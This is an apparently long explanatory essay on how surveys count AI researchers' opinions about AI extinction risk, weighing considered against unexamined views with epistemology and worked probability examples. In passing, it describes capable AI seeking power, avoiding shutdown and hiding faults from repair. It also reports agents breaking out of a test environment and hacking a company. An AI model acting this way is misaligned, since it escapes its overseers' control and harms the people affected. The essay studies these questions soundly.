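# Considered and unexamined opinions in counts of AI researchers

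## What is being counted, and why the counts disagree

AI researchers disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. Since at least 2009, groups have tried to measure that disagreement by surveying researchers. Others have counted signatures on public statements, or papers that take a side. People cite the results in policy arguments, usually as "most experts think" or "few experts think", but the results often conflict. One reason is that the counts don't separate people who have studied the question from people who have barely thought about it.

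Two large surveys show how different the results can look. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 authors from leading AI conferences and journals in October 2023. Some were asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers in the summer of 2024 to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk.

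Both results can be true of the same profession, because Grace and colleagues asked for a probability and O'Donovan and colleagues asked for a top worry. Someone who puts a 5% chance on extinction can consistently worry more about disinformation, which is already here. Most respondents to both surveys had probably not studied the matter. Only about a tenth of the authors Grace and colleagues surveyed had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed a wider pool, AI preprint authors, and there is little reason to think this group had studied the question more.

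### The argument and the replies to it

The argument that researchers have or have not engaged with starts from a difficulty that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, summed up as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Engineers give a system a goal by writing down an objective or by rewarding some behaviour in training, and both are imperfect stand-ins for what they want. A system rewarded for satisfied customers might learn to get customers to tick the "satisfied" box, which is a bug if the system is weak.

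The danger comes from systems that plan better than people do. Whatever its goal, such a system would usually get further with more money, more computing power and nobody interfering, and it would get nowhere if someone switched it off. Systems with different goals would therefore all have reason to gain power and avoid shutdown, even without malice, which specialists call instrumental convergence. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) describes the harm to humanity as a side effect, and its two writers add that they expect human-level AI later than AI scientists tend to. People normally find faults by running a system and repairing what goes wrong, but a capable enough system could hide the fault or prevent the repair.

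Two researchers can differ fairly modestly on each of these steps and still end up far apart on the conclusion, because the probabilities multiply. Four of the steps are that someone builds such systems, their goals come out wrong, they seek power as a result, and nobody manages to correct them. A person who gives each step an 80% chance, supposing the earlier ones hold, arrives at 41% for all four together. At 50% a step, the result is 6%.

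Researchers object to the argument for different reasons. Some deny that anyone will ever build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Russell discusses this objection in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, and is surprised to hear it from AI researchers. Others think superintelligence is too far off to plan for. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about common objections, and 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists) was "too far away to be worth worrying about". Only about one in ten invitees took part, so this figure is rough.

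Another reply is that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and dominate, but nothing comparable shapes software, which does what its users direct it to do. Of Field's respondents, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, and 35% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. The engineering argument for this confidence is that developers test their systems, release them gradually and learn from small failures long before a large one.

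Some researchers also think the whole focus is misplaced. O'Donovan and colleagues borrow from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor the idea of AI as a "normal technology", whose harms come mainly from how people deploy it. Many researchers accept the argument without finding it urgent. When Grace and colleagues presented Russell's version, 54% of respondents called the problem "very important" or "among the most important problems in the field", but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

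Some of these replies depend on when people gave them. Field's respondents answered well before July 2026. That month, OpenAI agents broke out of their testing environment and hacked the AI firm Hugging Face, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The incident weakens the assumption that containment holds, though it does not establish the argument for extinction.

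### Considered and unexamined opinions

A considered opinion is one that someone holds after meeting the main arguments on both sides and thinking them through. An unexamined opinion is one given without studying those arguments, and people often form it while answering a survey. Either kind of opinion can be on either side. For example, one researcher may know the argument above thoroughly and think its second step is wrong, while another may put the chance of extinction at 20% based on a few headlines.

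Engagement means how far a person has read, discussed and thought about the arguments on AI risk, whatever they concluded. It comes in degrees and is hard to measure. Field asked about vocabulary and found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the phrase. This suggests low engagement, though someone could easily have worked out the idea without ever hearing the term.

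People also disagree about whether unworried researchers have considered the matter. An AI researcher writing in Readly's *Facing ai extinction* (2023) had long assumed that colleagues must have good reasons for their calm. After ten years in the field, the writer concluded that the main reasons were "cultural and historical": several waves of hype had come to nothing, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. This is one person's impression of a large profession. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) goes much further, drawing parallels with other kinds of scientific scepticism and proposing ways to reduce doubt among AI researchers. Trying to reduce doubt is reasonable only if the doubters are mistaken, which someone counting opinions cannot assume.

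A no-position response is a paper, an answer or a person that takes no side on the question being counted. The denominator is the full group of which supporters or opponents are counted as a share. Anyone who publishes a percentage has to decide whether to include no-position responses in the denominator, and that decision can affect the result more than anything else. Suppose that 40 papers out of 1,000 argue that AI poses an extinction risk, 10 argue that it does not, and 950 never raise the subject. Supporters are then 4% of all the papers and 80% of those that take a position. It would likewise be a mistake to assume that the 97% of O'Donovan's respondents who gave some other answer deny the risk. A researcher who wrote that unemployment was the biggest worry, for example, took no position on extinction.

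### What a count is for

The right denominator depends on what the count is for, and people use counts of AI researchers for at least three purposes.

The most modest use of these counts is to report what the field believes. AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey, gives a good reason for wanting to know: from public statements alone, it is hard to tell "a loud minority" from "the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg". For this purpose, every member of the field counts once. Researchers still hold the opinions they haven't examined, and leaving those out would misdescribe the profession. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding of the worries that O'Donovan and colleagues collected, similarly places the value of the answers "not in their predictive power" but in what they reveal about how people close to the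 technology perceive its risks.

Using the field's belief as evidence about the risk itself is more ambitious. A contributor to Econlib (2017), who admitted that they might know nothing about AI, thought that a sharp division among experts was reason enough for an outsider to take the threat seriously. That inference works only to the extent that the experts' answers respond to the facts, which is doubtful for those who have not thought much about the question. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most people answering such surveys perform "a careful risk analysis". Grace and colleagues similarly concede that their respondents are experts in AI research rather than in forecasting, and that their predictions should not be treated as a reliable guide to the truth. There are therefore grounds to give an unexamined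 answer less weight than a considered one when counting for this purpose. Giving it no weight would be harder to defend, since a specialist's hunch about what machines can do may still be worth something.

The boldest use of these counts is to claim a mandate, arguing that governments should adopt a policy because researchers favour it. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Whether such a result gives a mandate depends on whose agreement the policy needs. A researcher who has never studied extinction risk still has a stake in a pause that might halt their own work, and so has some claim to a say. But nobody can count that researcher on either side of a question they have not answered.

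O'Donovan and colleagues come close to this. They conclude from their survey that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that already concern the public, "rather than speculating on future potential risks". A tally of top worries cannot support that advice alone, though the advice may be sound. It also depends on the premise that the future risks are small, or that nothing useful can be done about them yet. Karanam, a co-author, does not claim that the survey answers can predict the size of those risks.

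### The exchange of 2016

Before the first clear case of the dispute in 2016, people argued largely with lists of names. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, for instance, answered a list by the writer Ramez Naam with its own list of eminent researchers who had spoken of the danger. Such lists have no denominator, so a reader cannot tell how common either view is.

In *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that AI far beyond human ability could be catastrophic, and he cited four surveys on when human-level AI might arrive. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, challenged the book in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, published in *MIT Technology Review*. He objected that the groups surveyed included participants in a conference in Thessaloniki and members of the Greek AI association, and that Bostrom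 had given neither response rates nor the wording of the questions. Etzioni sought his own numbers from the fellows of the AAAI, the main American association for AI research, which elects them for sustained contributions to the field.

In March 2016 the association sent 193 fellows a single question on Etzioni's behalf. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41%. Nobody chose the next 10 years. Six fellows (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that for 92.5% of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". In the title of his article, he presented this as a finding that experts saw no threat.

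Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked about timing but not about a threat. Russell himself had answered the survey with "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's reading counted one of the best-known proponents of the risk argument as unworried. Bostrom, too, thought that the surveys he cited gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell compared the case with climate change, where few people would ignore a danger because it was decades away. They also noted that the same replies would support the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

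They were right on the central point, that an answer of "more than 25 years" is compatible with any view of the danger. But the replies of the 20 fellows who answered "never" do bear on the danger, because superintelligence cannot pose a risk if it never arises. Those fellows made up a quarter of the respondents, far less than 92.5%. The 74 fellows in Etzioni's combined group were 92.5% of those who replied, but only 38% of those the association had asked.

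Dafoe and Russell's own number was not much more reliable. They cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of the respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Only 29 of the 100 had answered, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. "On balance bad" also includes outcomes much less severe than extinction.

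Etzioni responded that November, apologising for quoting a fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump and welcoming what he saw as agreement that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data. He did not address the objection that his data were about dates. His one-question survey also could not measure how much thought lay behind each reply. A fellow who had worked through *Superintelligence* could tick the same box as one who knew only the definition quoted in the question.

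## What casual and considered opinions are each evidence of

Those two fellows would have given the same answer, but an outsider might learn much more about superintelligence from one than from the other. An opinion is evidence to the extent that its holder would have said something else if the facts had been different. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is sometimes right, but nobody can learn the temperature from it. Likewise, nobody can learn much about whether AI is safe from a researcher who would call it safe either way. This theory comes from philosophers of knowledge, who mostly developed it for other subjects.

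### The likelihood ratio

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice should choose between specialists who disagree, and treats each specialist's belief as a piece of evidence. Its strength is a likelihood ratio. For a claim H, this is the probability that the person would believe H if H were true, divided by the probability that they would believe H if H were false:

P(person believes H | H is true) ÷ P(person believes H | H is false)

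Anyone who learns of the belief should multiply their odds on H by this ratio. A ratio of 3 triples the odds, a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

Suppose H is the claim that advanced AI would probably escape human control, and a reader is 20% confident in it, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that 60% of the researchers who have studied the question would believe H if it were true, and 20% would if it were false. Among those who have not studied it, the figures are 12% and 10%. With these invented numbers, one researcher's answer should change the reader's confidence much more if that researcher has studied the question.

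| Has the researcher studied the question? | Do they believe H? | Likelihood ratio | Reader's confidence in H afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3 | 43% |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | 11% |
| No | Yes | 1.2 | 23% |
| No | No | 0.98 | just under 20% |

The last row probably describes more AI researchers than any other. Their answer is barely evidence, because nearly all of them would give it whether or not H is true. A large number of such answers can make up for this if people form their opinions independently. With these figures, six unexamined opinions in favour of H are worth about as much as one considered opinion in favour, while it takes about 31 unexamined opinions against H to match one considered opinion against it.

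Study does not guarantee a high ratio. A person who would have ended up worried whatever they read has a ratio of 1, even after years of reading. Goldman separates a field's main questions from its secondary questions, which concern the existing arguments and what leading researchers think of them. Someone who knows only the secondary questions well is an expert in a weak sense. A person who has engaged with AI risk is an expert in at least that sense, but may still be wrong about the danger.

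### What a researcher can know without the arguments

AI researchers who have never read about extinction risk still know from experience, unlike most people, how often trained systems behave in ways nobody intended, how well the fixes hold, and how quickly the methods improve. If those facts were different, some of their answers would be too, so their opinions are evidence about the technology.

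This knowledge bears on only part of the argument for catastrophe. It helps researchers judge whether anyone will build systems that plan better than people and, to some degree, whether the systems' goals would come out wrong and whether engineers could correct them. But the claim that such systems would seek power whatever their goals rests on reasoning. A researcher who has never come across that reasoning would give the same survey answer whether or not it was sound, so the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 for that step.

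In a simplified, two-step version of the argument, a reader gives a 50% chance that such systems are feasible and a 20% chance that they would escape control if someone built them, so the danger has a probability of 10%. Suppose that 15% of researchers who haven't read the arguments would worry if the systems were feasible and 5% would worry if they weren't, and that the soundness of the arguments doesn't affect either figure. When one of these researchers is worried, the reader's confidence in feasibility rises from 50% to 75%, and the probability of danger rises to 15%. A second worried researcher, answering independently, raises it to 18%. More worried researchers can't raise it above 20%, because their answers give the reader no information about whether the systems would escape control.

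Unexamined scepticism isn't limited in this way. If nearly everyone who worked with the technology judged such systems impossible, and would have judged otherwise had they been possible, the reader could reasonably put the danger close to zero. This would hold even if none of them had studied the danger, since the argument for it fails if any one of its steps fails. A field's unexamined scepticism can therefore be stronger evidence than its unexamined worry, but only if it comes from a judgement about the technology. A researcher who is unworried because the subject never came up has made no such judgement, and most surveys can't be used to separate these researchers from those who have.

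### When numbers count

Even so, there are many unexamined opinions, and weak pieces of evidence can add up. Kelly (2011) takes up this problem in *Consensus Gentium* by examining an old argument that widespread belief in God is evidence that God exists. He argues that other people's beliefs are relevant for two reasons. Other people may have evidence that we lack, in which case their beliefs can stand in for it. And when everyone has the same evidence, other people's conclusions are a check on whether we have understood it correctly.

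An unexamined opinion about AI risk can reflect a researcher's experience of the technology, but it can't help test the arguments, because someone who hasn't encountered them hasn't reacted to them. The opinions of people who studied the arguments and were unconvinced are especially valuable for testing them.

Kelly's urn example shows why it would still be wrong to discard the opinions of less informed people. One person watches ten draws from an urn of black and white marbles, with each marble put back after it is drawn, and another person watches the next six. The first sees seven black marbles and estimates that 70% are black, while the second sees two and estimates 33%. The first estimate is better, but the person who made it should still lower it to about 56%, the share of black marbles in all sixteen draws. If twenty people had each watched six separate draws, their 120 draws would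 far outweigh the first person's ten.

By this reasoning, hundreds of researchers who each know a little could outweigh a few dozen who know a lot, but only if they have seen at least partly different evidence. Researchers who have not studied AI risk may well be relying on the same few headlines and the mood of the same few departments. Kelly illustrates this with a maths problem that ten people try to solve. If all ten separately arrive at 138, anyone should accept the answer, and if nine do, the tenth should normally give way even if he is the best mathematician of the group. But if the others all copied from one person, their answers together are no stronger evidence than that person's answer alone.

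Kelly therefore treats a majority opinion as evidence when the best explanation of why most people hold it involves its being true. A plausible rival explanation weakens that evidence, even if there are no independent grounds for it. The AI researcher who attributed colleagues' calm to cultural and historical causes offered such an explanation. Sceptics can likewise suggest that worried researchers got the idea from science fiction or from each other. Either explanation would make a headcount less useful, to the degree that it is plausible.

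Kelly also points to the television quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, where asking the studio audience worked far better than phoning a knowledgeable friend. The comparison is less helpful for AI than it looks. Audience members who don't know the answer tend to spread their guesses across the options, so those who do know can determine which answer gets the most votes. Researchers who have never considered extinction probably won't split evenly, because most will probably not be worried. If that is a mistake, asking more of them won't correct it.

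Goldman gives the requirement of independence a mathematical form. If an outsider already knows that one expert, X, believes H, then learning that Y believes it too adds something only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If someone agrees with another person 80% of the time, whether or not that person is right, their agreement adds no evidence for that person's opinion. Goldman also doesn't assume by default that people's opinions are independent, because people in one field so often follow the same few experts. A small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another.

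Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Some followers do add evidence, such as those who took care over whom to follow. In any case, the problem affects both sides of the AI debate, since unworried researchers may be repeating what their supervisors think, and worried ones may have read the same book and joined the same circle of friends.

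Besides agreement among experts, Goldman lists four kinds of evidence that a novice can use: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records. Little of this evidence is available for a survey respondent who hasn't studied the question, since they have no arguments to offer and their credentials are for building AI systems. To show how interests can matter, Goldman cites research on studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. AI researchers often have a stake in the technology's success, and people who study its dangers for a living have a stake in the dangers being real. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Nobody can have one on human extinction, but researchers can build one on shorter-term questions, such as what AI systems will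 be able to do in two years.

### People with good judgement and missing information

An AI researcher can be an excellent judge of evidence and still be missing some. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, explains how to use the opinion of such a person. His example is a weather forecaster whose judgement he trusts completely, and who puts the chance of rain at 5%. The forecaster does not know that Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds. It would be foolish for him to adopt the 5%, and also foolish to ignore the forecaster. He should believe what the forecaster would believe if she knew about the seeding. In symbols,

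P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | X)

where P is Elga's own probability, P′ is the advisor's, and X is the information that only Elga has.

The same goes for a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% without having met the main arguments. An outsider who has read them, and who trusts the researcher's judgement, should want to know what the researcher would say after reading them too. That figure could be higher than 5%, but it could also be lower, because a specialist may spot a technical flaw that an outsider would miss. It can't be worked out from the answers to an ordinary survey. Elga adds that nobody deserves complete deference in practice, since he would conclude that the forecaster was crazy if she predicted a rain of eggplants.

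For the more common case of partial trust, Elga proposes the "equal weight view". When two people disagree, each should consider how likely they would have thought they were to be right in such a disagreement, before working through the question and learning the other's answer. If they would have said 50%, they should stay at 50%. Someone who knew in advance that the other person was better informed should defer accordingly. Elga accepts that the opinions of 99 equally good and independent judges should far outweigh a person's own, however carefully that person has thought.

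He argues for the rule by imagining two friends who judge a long series of horse races and start with equal respect for each other. If one of them assumes a 70% chance of being right whenever they disagree, that friend will, after enough disagreements, become almost certain of being the better judge without ever having checked a result. A worried specialist makes the same mistake by taking colleagues' lack of worry as proof of their poor judgement, and so does a sceptic who infers from other people's worry that they are gullible.

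Deciding who counts as an equal is hard in practice without looking at what they believe. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Ann doesn't regard Beth as equally likely to be right, because she thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and other connected questions. Elga thinks this can be reasonable, and that it explains why people mostly count as equals those who already agree with them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to give considered opinions more weight. A researcher who is worried about AI may suspect that anyone who denies AI systems could resist shutdown hasn't thought about the matter, and an unworried researcher may suspect the same of anyone who believes they could. Their lists of people who have thought seriously about AI risk could therefore differ a good deal. A fair measure of engagement has to record what people have read and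 discussed, and whoever designs it has to settle it before seeing which side those people took.

### What the holder of an unexamined opinion should think

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne asks how confident people should be when they know there is evidence they haven't seen. Milburn (2023), in *Unpossessed Evidence*, describes one of Ballantyne's examples. Sammy formed a view about free will years ago, after reading a dozen articles and a couple of books. Walking through a library, she notices several dozen more books on the subject, some of which argue against her view. Ballantyne reasons that Sammy has very likely missed something that would undermine her belief, and that learning this is a reason to give it up unless she has some reason to discount what she has missed.

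Most AI researchers have read less about AI risk than Sammy had about free will, so they are in a weaker position than she was. Ballantyne's argument applies equally to a researcher who is sure that AI is harmless and to one whose alarm comes from headlines. The books they haven't read contain arguments in both directions, which gives them reason to be less confident but not to switch sides.

Philosophers disagree about how much unread evidence should lower a person's confidence. Milburn distinguishes evidence that makes a belief unreasonable from evidence that calls for only a little less confidence, and denies that Ballantyne's arguments establish the stronger result. He also points out that nobody should keep lowering their confidence for the same reason, so once Sammy has allowed for the unread books, thinking about them again should change nothing. Fantl, in a review of Ballantyne's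 2019 book *Knowing Our Limits*, argues that a person's evidence as a whole can justify keeping a belief even when they can't answer an objection to it. For example, people can know that a trick proof that 2 equals 1 contains an error without being able to find it. A researcher might say the same about arguments for AI catastrophe, though the claim that AI is safe is much less certain than arithmetic. In *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, Goldberg argues that philosophers have drawn too strong a conclusion from some well-known thought experiments, which show that unseen evidence can undermine knowledge but not that it makes a belief unjustified.

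For someone counting opinions, whether a belief responds to the facts matters more than whether it is reasonable. Kelly imagines framing a butler for a crime so skilfully that everybody reasonably believes the butler did it. Their agreement gives Kelly no reason to think so, because he knows they would believe it whether or not it was true. Likewise, researchers who are unworried about AI may be entirely reasonable, given what they have seen, and still provide almost no evidence that AI is safe.

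### Why a gap between the engaged and the unengaged proves little

It might seem that survey data could settle the matter. If people who have studied the question worry much more than people who haven't, then perhaps the others would worry too if they studied it. Imagine a survey of 1,000 researchers with these results:

| | Worried | Not worried | Total | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied the question | 60 | 90 | 150 | 40% |
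| Did not study it | 40 | 810 | 850 | 4.7% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

The researchers who studied the question are more than eight times as likely to be worried as those who did not. At least three different histories could have produced this table.

One explanation is a selection effect, in which people who already held a view were more likely to study the question. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 were worried from the start. They had more reason to read about AI risk, so 60% of them did, compared with 10% of the other 900. The engaged group would then have 60 worried and 90 unworried people, as in the table, although nobody had changed their mind. That group would be 40% worried only because of who chose to read, and if all 1,000 had studied the question, 10% would be worried.

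Another is a pure learning effect, in which study changed people's minds. Suppose that 150 people came to study the question by chance, and that 7 of them were already worried, about the same proportion as among everyone else. After studying the arguments, 53 of the other 143, or 37%, became worried too, making 60 in all. If the remaining 850 people also studied the question and reacted the same way, about 300 of them would join the 40 who were already worried. The total would then be about 400, or 40% of the field.

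Attrition is a third possible explanation for the table. Some people study the arguments, reject them and return to other work. Years later they tell a survey that they give the subject little thought, and the surveyors count them as unengaged. Suppose 500 people studied the question, and 60 became worried and stayed interested. Of the 440 who were not convinced, 90 stayed interested and 350 moved on. The table would look the same, but only 12% of those who had ever studied the arguments would be worried, compared with 8% of the 500 who never had. If everyone in the field studied the arguments, and study had the same effect on all of them, about 12% would be worried. Some researchers may also become so worried that they leave for policy work and no longer appear in surveys of the field.

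All three histories predict the table exactly, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1, and the table gives no reason to prefer one to another. The truth is probably a mixture of the three, but the proportions can't be determined from the table. Other observations would distinguish them better, as the predictions below show.

| | Selection | Learning | Attrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried if all 1,000 studied the question | 100 | about 400 | about 120 |
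| Worried among 200 unengaged people, chosen at random, after they study it | about 9 | about 80 | about 14 |
| Unengaged people who once studied it | 0 | 0 | 350 |

The most direct test is to choose unengaged researchers at random, have them study the arguments on both sides, and ask for their views before and after. With 200 participants, 80 worried people would be easy to distinguish from 9, but 14 would be much harder to distinguish from 9. The test could therefore confirm or rule out a large learning effect, but it might not separate selection from attrition. To separate those, surveyors would have to ask whether people had ever studied the question, as well as how much they think about it now. They could also follow a group of new readers for several years and keep surveying those who lose interest.

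Without an experiment, it would help to know why people began reading. Students who were taught the arguments in a compulsory course are closer to a random sample than people who went looking for them. Surveyors can also ask people whether they were worried before they began reading, though people may misremember how they formed an opinion.

Even a large learning effect would not prove that the persuaded researchers were right. People can change their minds because an argument is sound, because it is well written, or because a teacher they admire believes it. An experimenter could test for this by giving one group the real argument and another group a version with a deliberate error in one step. If both versions persuaded the same share of each group, being persuaded would be almost no evidence that the step was sound, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.

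## Whether declining to engage counts as disagreeing

Experiments of this kind need people who will study the arguments, and many AI researchers never have. Anyone counting opinions still has to decide how to classify those researchers. Counting them all as disagreeing would suit sceptics, while worried researchers would benefit from leaving them all out. Either choice treats them as a single group, but they have very different reasons for not engaging.

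### Five ways of not engaging

Some researchers have never heard the arguments for AI risk. They may have seen a headline about killer robots, but nobody has told them why a system might resist being switched off. These people have no view on the risk or on how much attention it deserves.

Others have heard a summary and set it aside without deciding whether it was right. Most of them have no view either, though a few keep wondering about it and are better described as undecided.

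A researcher may also hear the same summary and quickly judge it wrong. Someone who thinks "software has no drive to survive" and goes back to work has disagreed about the risk, even if they gave it little thought, because they have rejected a step of the argument.

Some people refuse to engage on principle. They may think that nobody can put a meaningful probability on an unprecedented event, or that joining the debate gives it undeserved credibility. They can refuse surveys too, as Thomas Dietterich did when he declined to take the one by Grace and colleagues. People who refuse on principle are objecting to the question or the debate, and could hold almost any opinion of the risk.

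Finally, some researchers think the subject is a poor use of time whether or not the argument is right, for instance because they believe nobody can do useful safety work on systems that don't exist yet. They disagree with worried colleagues about priorities, but not necessarily about the size of the risk. Many of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed thought the problem was important but not urgent.

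### Having no view and being undecided

Many questionnaires record both "no view" and "undecided" as "don't know". The philosopher Jane Friedman has argued that they are different states of mind. *Suspended Judgment* (Friedman, 2013) points out that cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, yet nobody would call them undecided about it. The same is true of questions that people understand. Most people have no belief about whether Charles de Gaulle walked along the Seine on 24 July 1967, but they aren't undecided about it until someone asks.

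She also argued that starting to think about a question isn't enough to make someone undecided. In her example, two readers consider whether her mother was a juror in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. The first quickly sees that she has no evidence and suspends judgement. The second begins to think it over, but the plumber arrives and he forgets the question. Neither has a belief about whether the mother was a juror, but only the first is undecided.

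Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, connects suspending judgement with inquiry, arguing that people suspend judgement on a question when they want to answer it, even if they are doing nothing about it at the moment. Friedman (2024), in *suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, uses "null state" for the condition of someone who believes no answer to a question and has no attitude to the question at all. She has changed her mind about part of the plumber case, and now holds that anyone wondering about a question is suspending judgement while they wonder.

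If that is right, a researcher who has never thought about extinction becomes undecided on reading the survey question, and may return to the null state a minute after submitting the form. Their "don't know" looks the same as that of a colleague who has puzzled over the question for ten years, but only the colleague's answer gives an outsider evidence about the arguments. If 600 people had studied the arguments and remained undecided, that would suggest that neither side has a decisive case.

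Asking for a probability doesn't solve this problem, because a person in the null state can still type a number. Grace and colleagues reported a median of 5%, but some of their respondents may have picked a number in a few seconds that they would not have given a week later.

The philosopher Matthew McGrath objects that people can be undecided without being curious. He imagines someone who has to judge whether an employee should lose their job, and who will get better evidence next week. To avoid jumping to a conclusion, this person stops caring about the answer until then. McGrath thinks they are still suspending judgement. Friedman replies that a person who had lost all interest would be back in the null state, but that someone with even a mild interest still counts as undecided.

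The dispute matters for researchers who have stopped looking into how dangerous AI will be because they concluded that nobody can know. They probably still care at least a little whether humanity survives, so on Friedman's account they can count as undecided. Counting them that way also seems better in a survey, since they have made a judgement about the evidence. But "nobody can know" is a stronger claim than "I don't know". In *Agnosticism*, Graham Oppy notes that he can be undecided about whether you had Weetbix for breakfast, but that it would be absurd for him to infer that you don't know. Similarly, researchers who have no idea how large the risk is can't conclude from that alone that specialists have no idea either.

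### Too many arguments and too little time

Rational dismissal means reasonably setting an argument aside without examining it in detail, which everyone has to do. A researcher who came across twenty alarming arguments about AI in a year, on subjects from electricity use to election fraud, would need five working weeks to give each one ten hours. It is sensible to choose which to examine using signs that are quick to check, such as who is making the argument and whether it concerns one's own work.

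By those signs, extinction risk should come fairly high on an AI researcher's list, because it concerns what they build and some of the best-known people in the field take it seriously. Lack of time is a better excuse for a nurse or a bricklayer than for someone who works on AI. Being too busy excuses a researcher for not reading the argument, but it leaves them with no view on the subject and no grounds for saying the argument is false.

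Reading the argument might not help much either. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex until 2020, describes being convinced by Immanuel Velikovsky, a pseudohistorian who proposed his own chronology of the ancient world. A rebuttal then convinced him Velikovsky was wrong, and Velikovsky's reply convinced him again. He concluded that in subjects he didn't know well, a skilled arguer could persuade him of false things about as easily as true ones. Being persuaded was therefore almost no evidence that a claim was true (a likelihood ratio of about 1), and the right response was to keep the opinion he had started with.

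Many AI researchers could say the same about parts of the argument for catastrophe. They are well placed to check how often training produces the intended behaviour. But most of them are amateurs on the claim that capable systems with almost any goal would seek power, and Alexander's policy is more reasonable there. Following the policy only means keeping one's starting opinion, though, and it is hard to say what that should be. Velikovsky's readers could fall back on what historians had established about the ancient world, but there is no established body of knowledge about machines that plan better than people.

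The policy applies equally to clever arguments that AI is safe. Alexander adds that he is glad some people still take strange arguments seriously, because they are the ones who discover when an assumption everyone shares is wrong. He evidently didn't class AI risk with Velikovsky's theories, since he later compiled the list of worried researchers on his blog.

### Knowing that a conclusion is false

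Jeremy Fantl defends a bolder form of dismissal, in which a person keeps a belief at full strength despite an argument they can't fault. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind and Replies*, sets out the reasoning in three steps:

1. A person can know that a disputed claim is true even when every step of an argument against it looks compelling and they can't find the flaw.
2. People should do whatever their knowledge gives them decisive reason to do. Someone who knows that a glass contains petrol shouldn't drink from it.
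3. The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to let it change one's confidence.

On Fantl's view, someone who knows an argument's conclusion is false should disregard the argument. Fantl means this to cover real controversies, such as vaccination and who shot John F. Kennedy, as well as trick arguments. The view also answers worried researchers' complaint that their colleagues haven't engaged with their arguments. Fantl holds that this criticism isn't sufficient, because the critic has to show that the other person doesn't know what they claim to know.

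With AI risk, that is usually easy to show. Few people would say they know that something won't happen while giving it a one-in-twenty chance, so the median respondent in the survey by Grace and colleagues can't use this defence. Only researchers who are practically certain can use it, such as those who think superintelligence is impossible, and whether it succeeds depends on their reasons. A physicist can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without finding the faulty part, because the conservation of energy rules out every such machine. AI researchers know of no law that rules out superintelligence, or that guarantees people could control it.

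Surveyors can use Fantl's account of open-mindedness even if they reject his conclusion. He says a person is open-minded about an argument if they are willing to become less confident in their view when, after spending time on the argument, they still find each step compelling and can't find a flaw. By this standard, hours of reading don't prove that a person was open-minded about an argument. Someone could spend a career studying Zeno's arguments against motion without ever considering that he might be right. A survey could ask, "If you studied this argument and couldn't find anything wrong with it, would you become more worried?"

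Fantl's reasoning leads to a well-known paradox, which Gilbert Harman published and credited to Saul Kripke. If a researcher knows that AI will never be dangerous, then any evidence that it will be is misleading, because it supports something false. People should disregard evidence that they know to be misleading. The researcher can therefore decide today to ignore all future evidence of danger, which is dogmatic even though each step of the argument seems acceptable.

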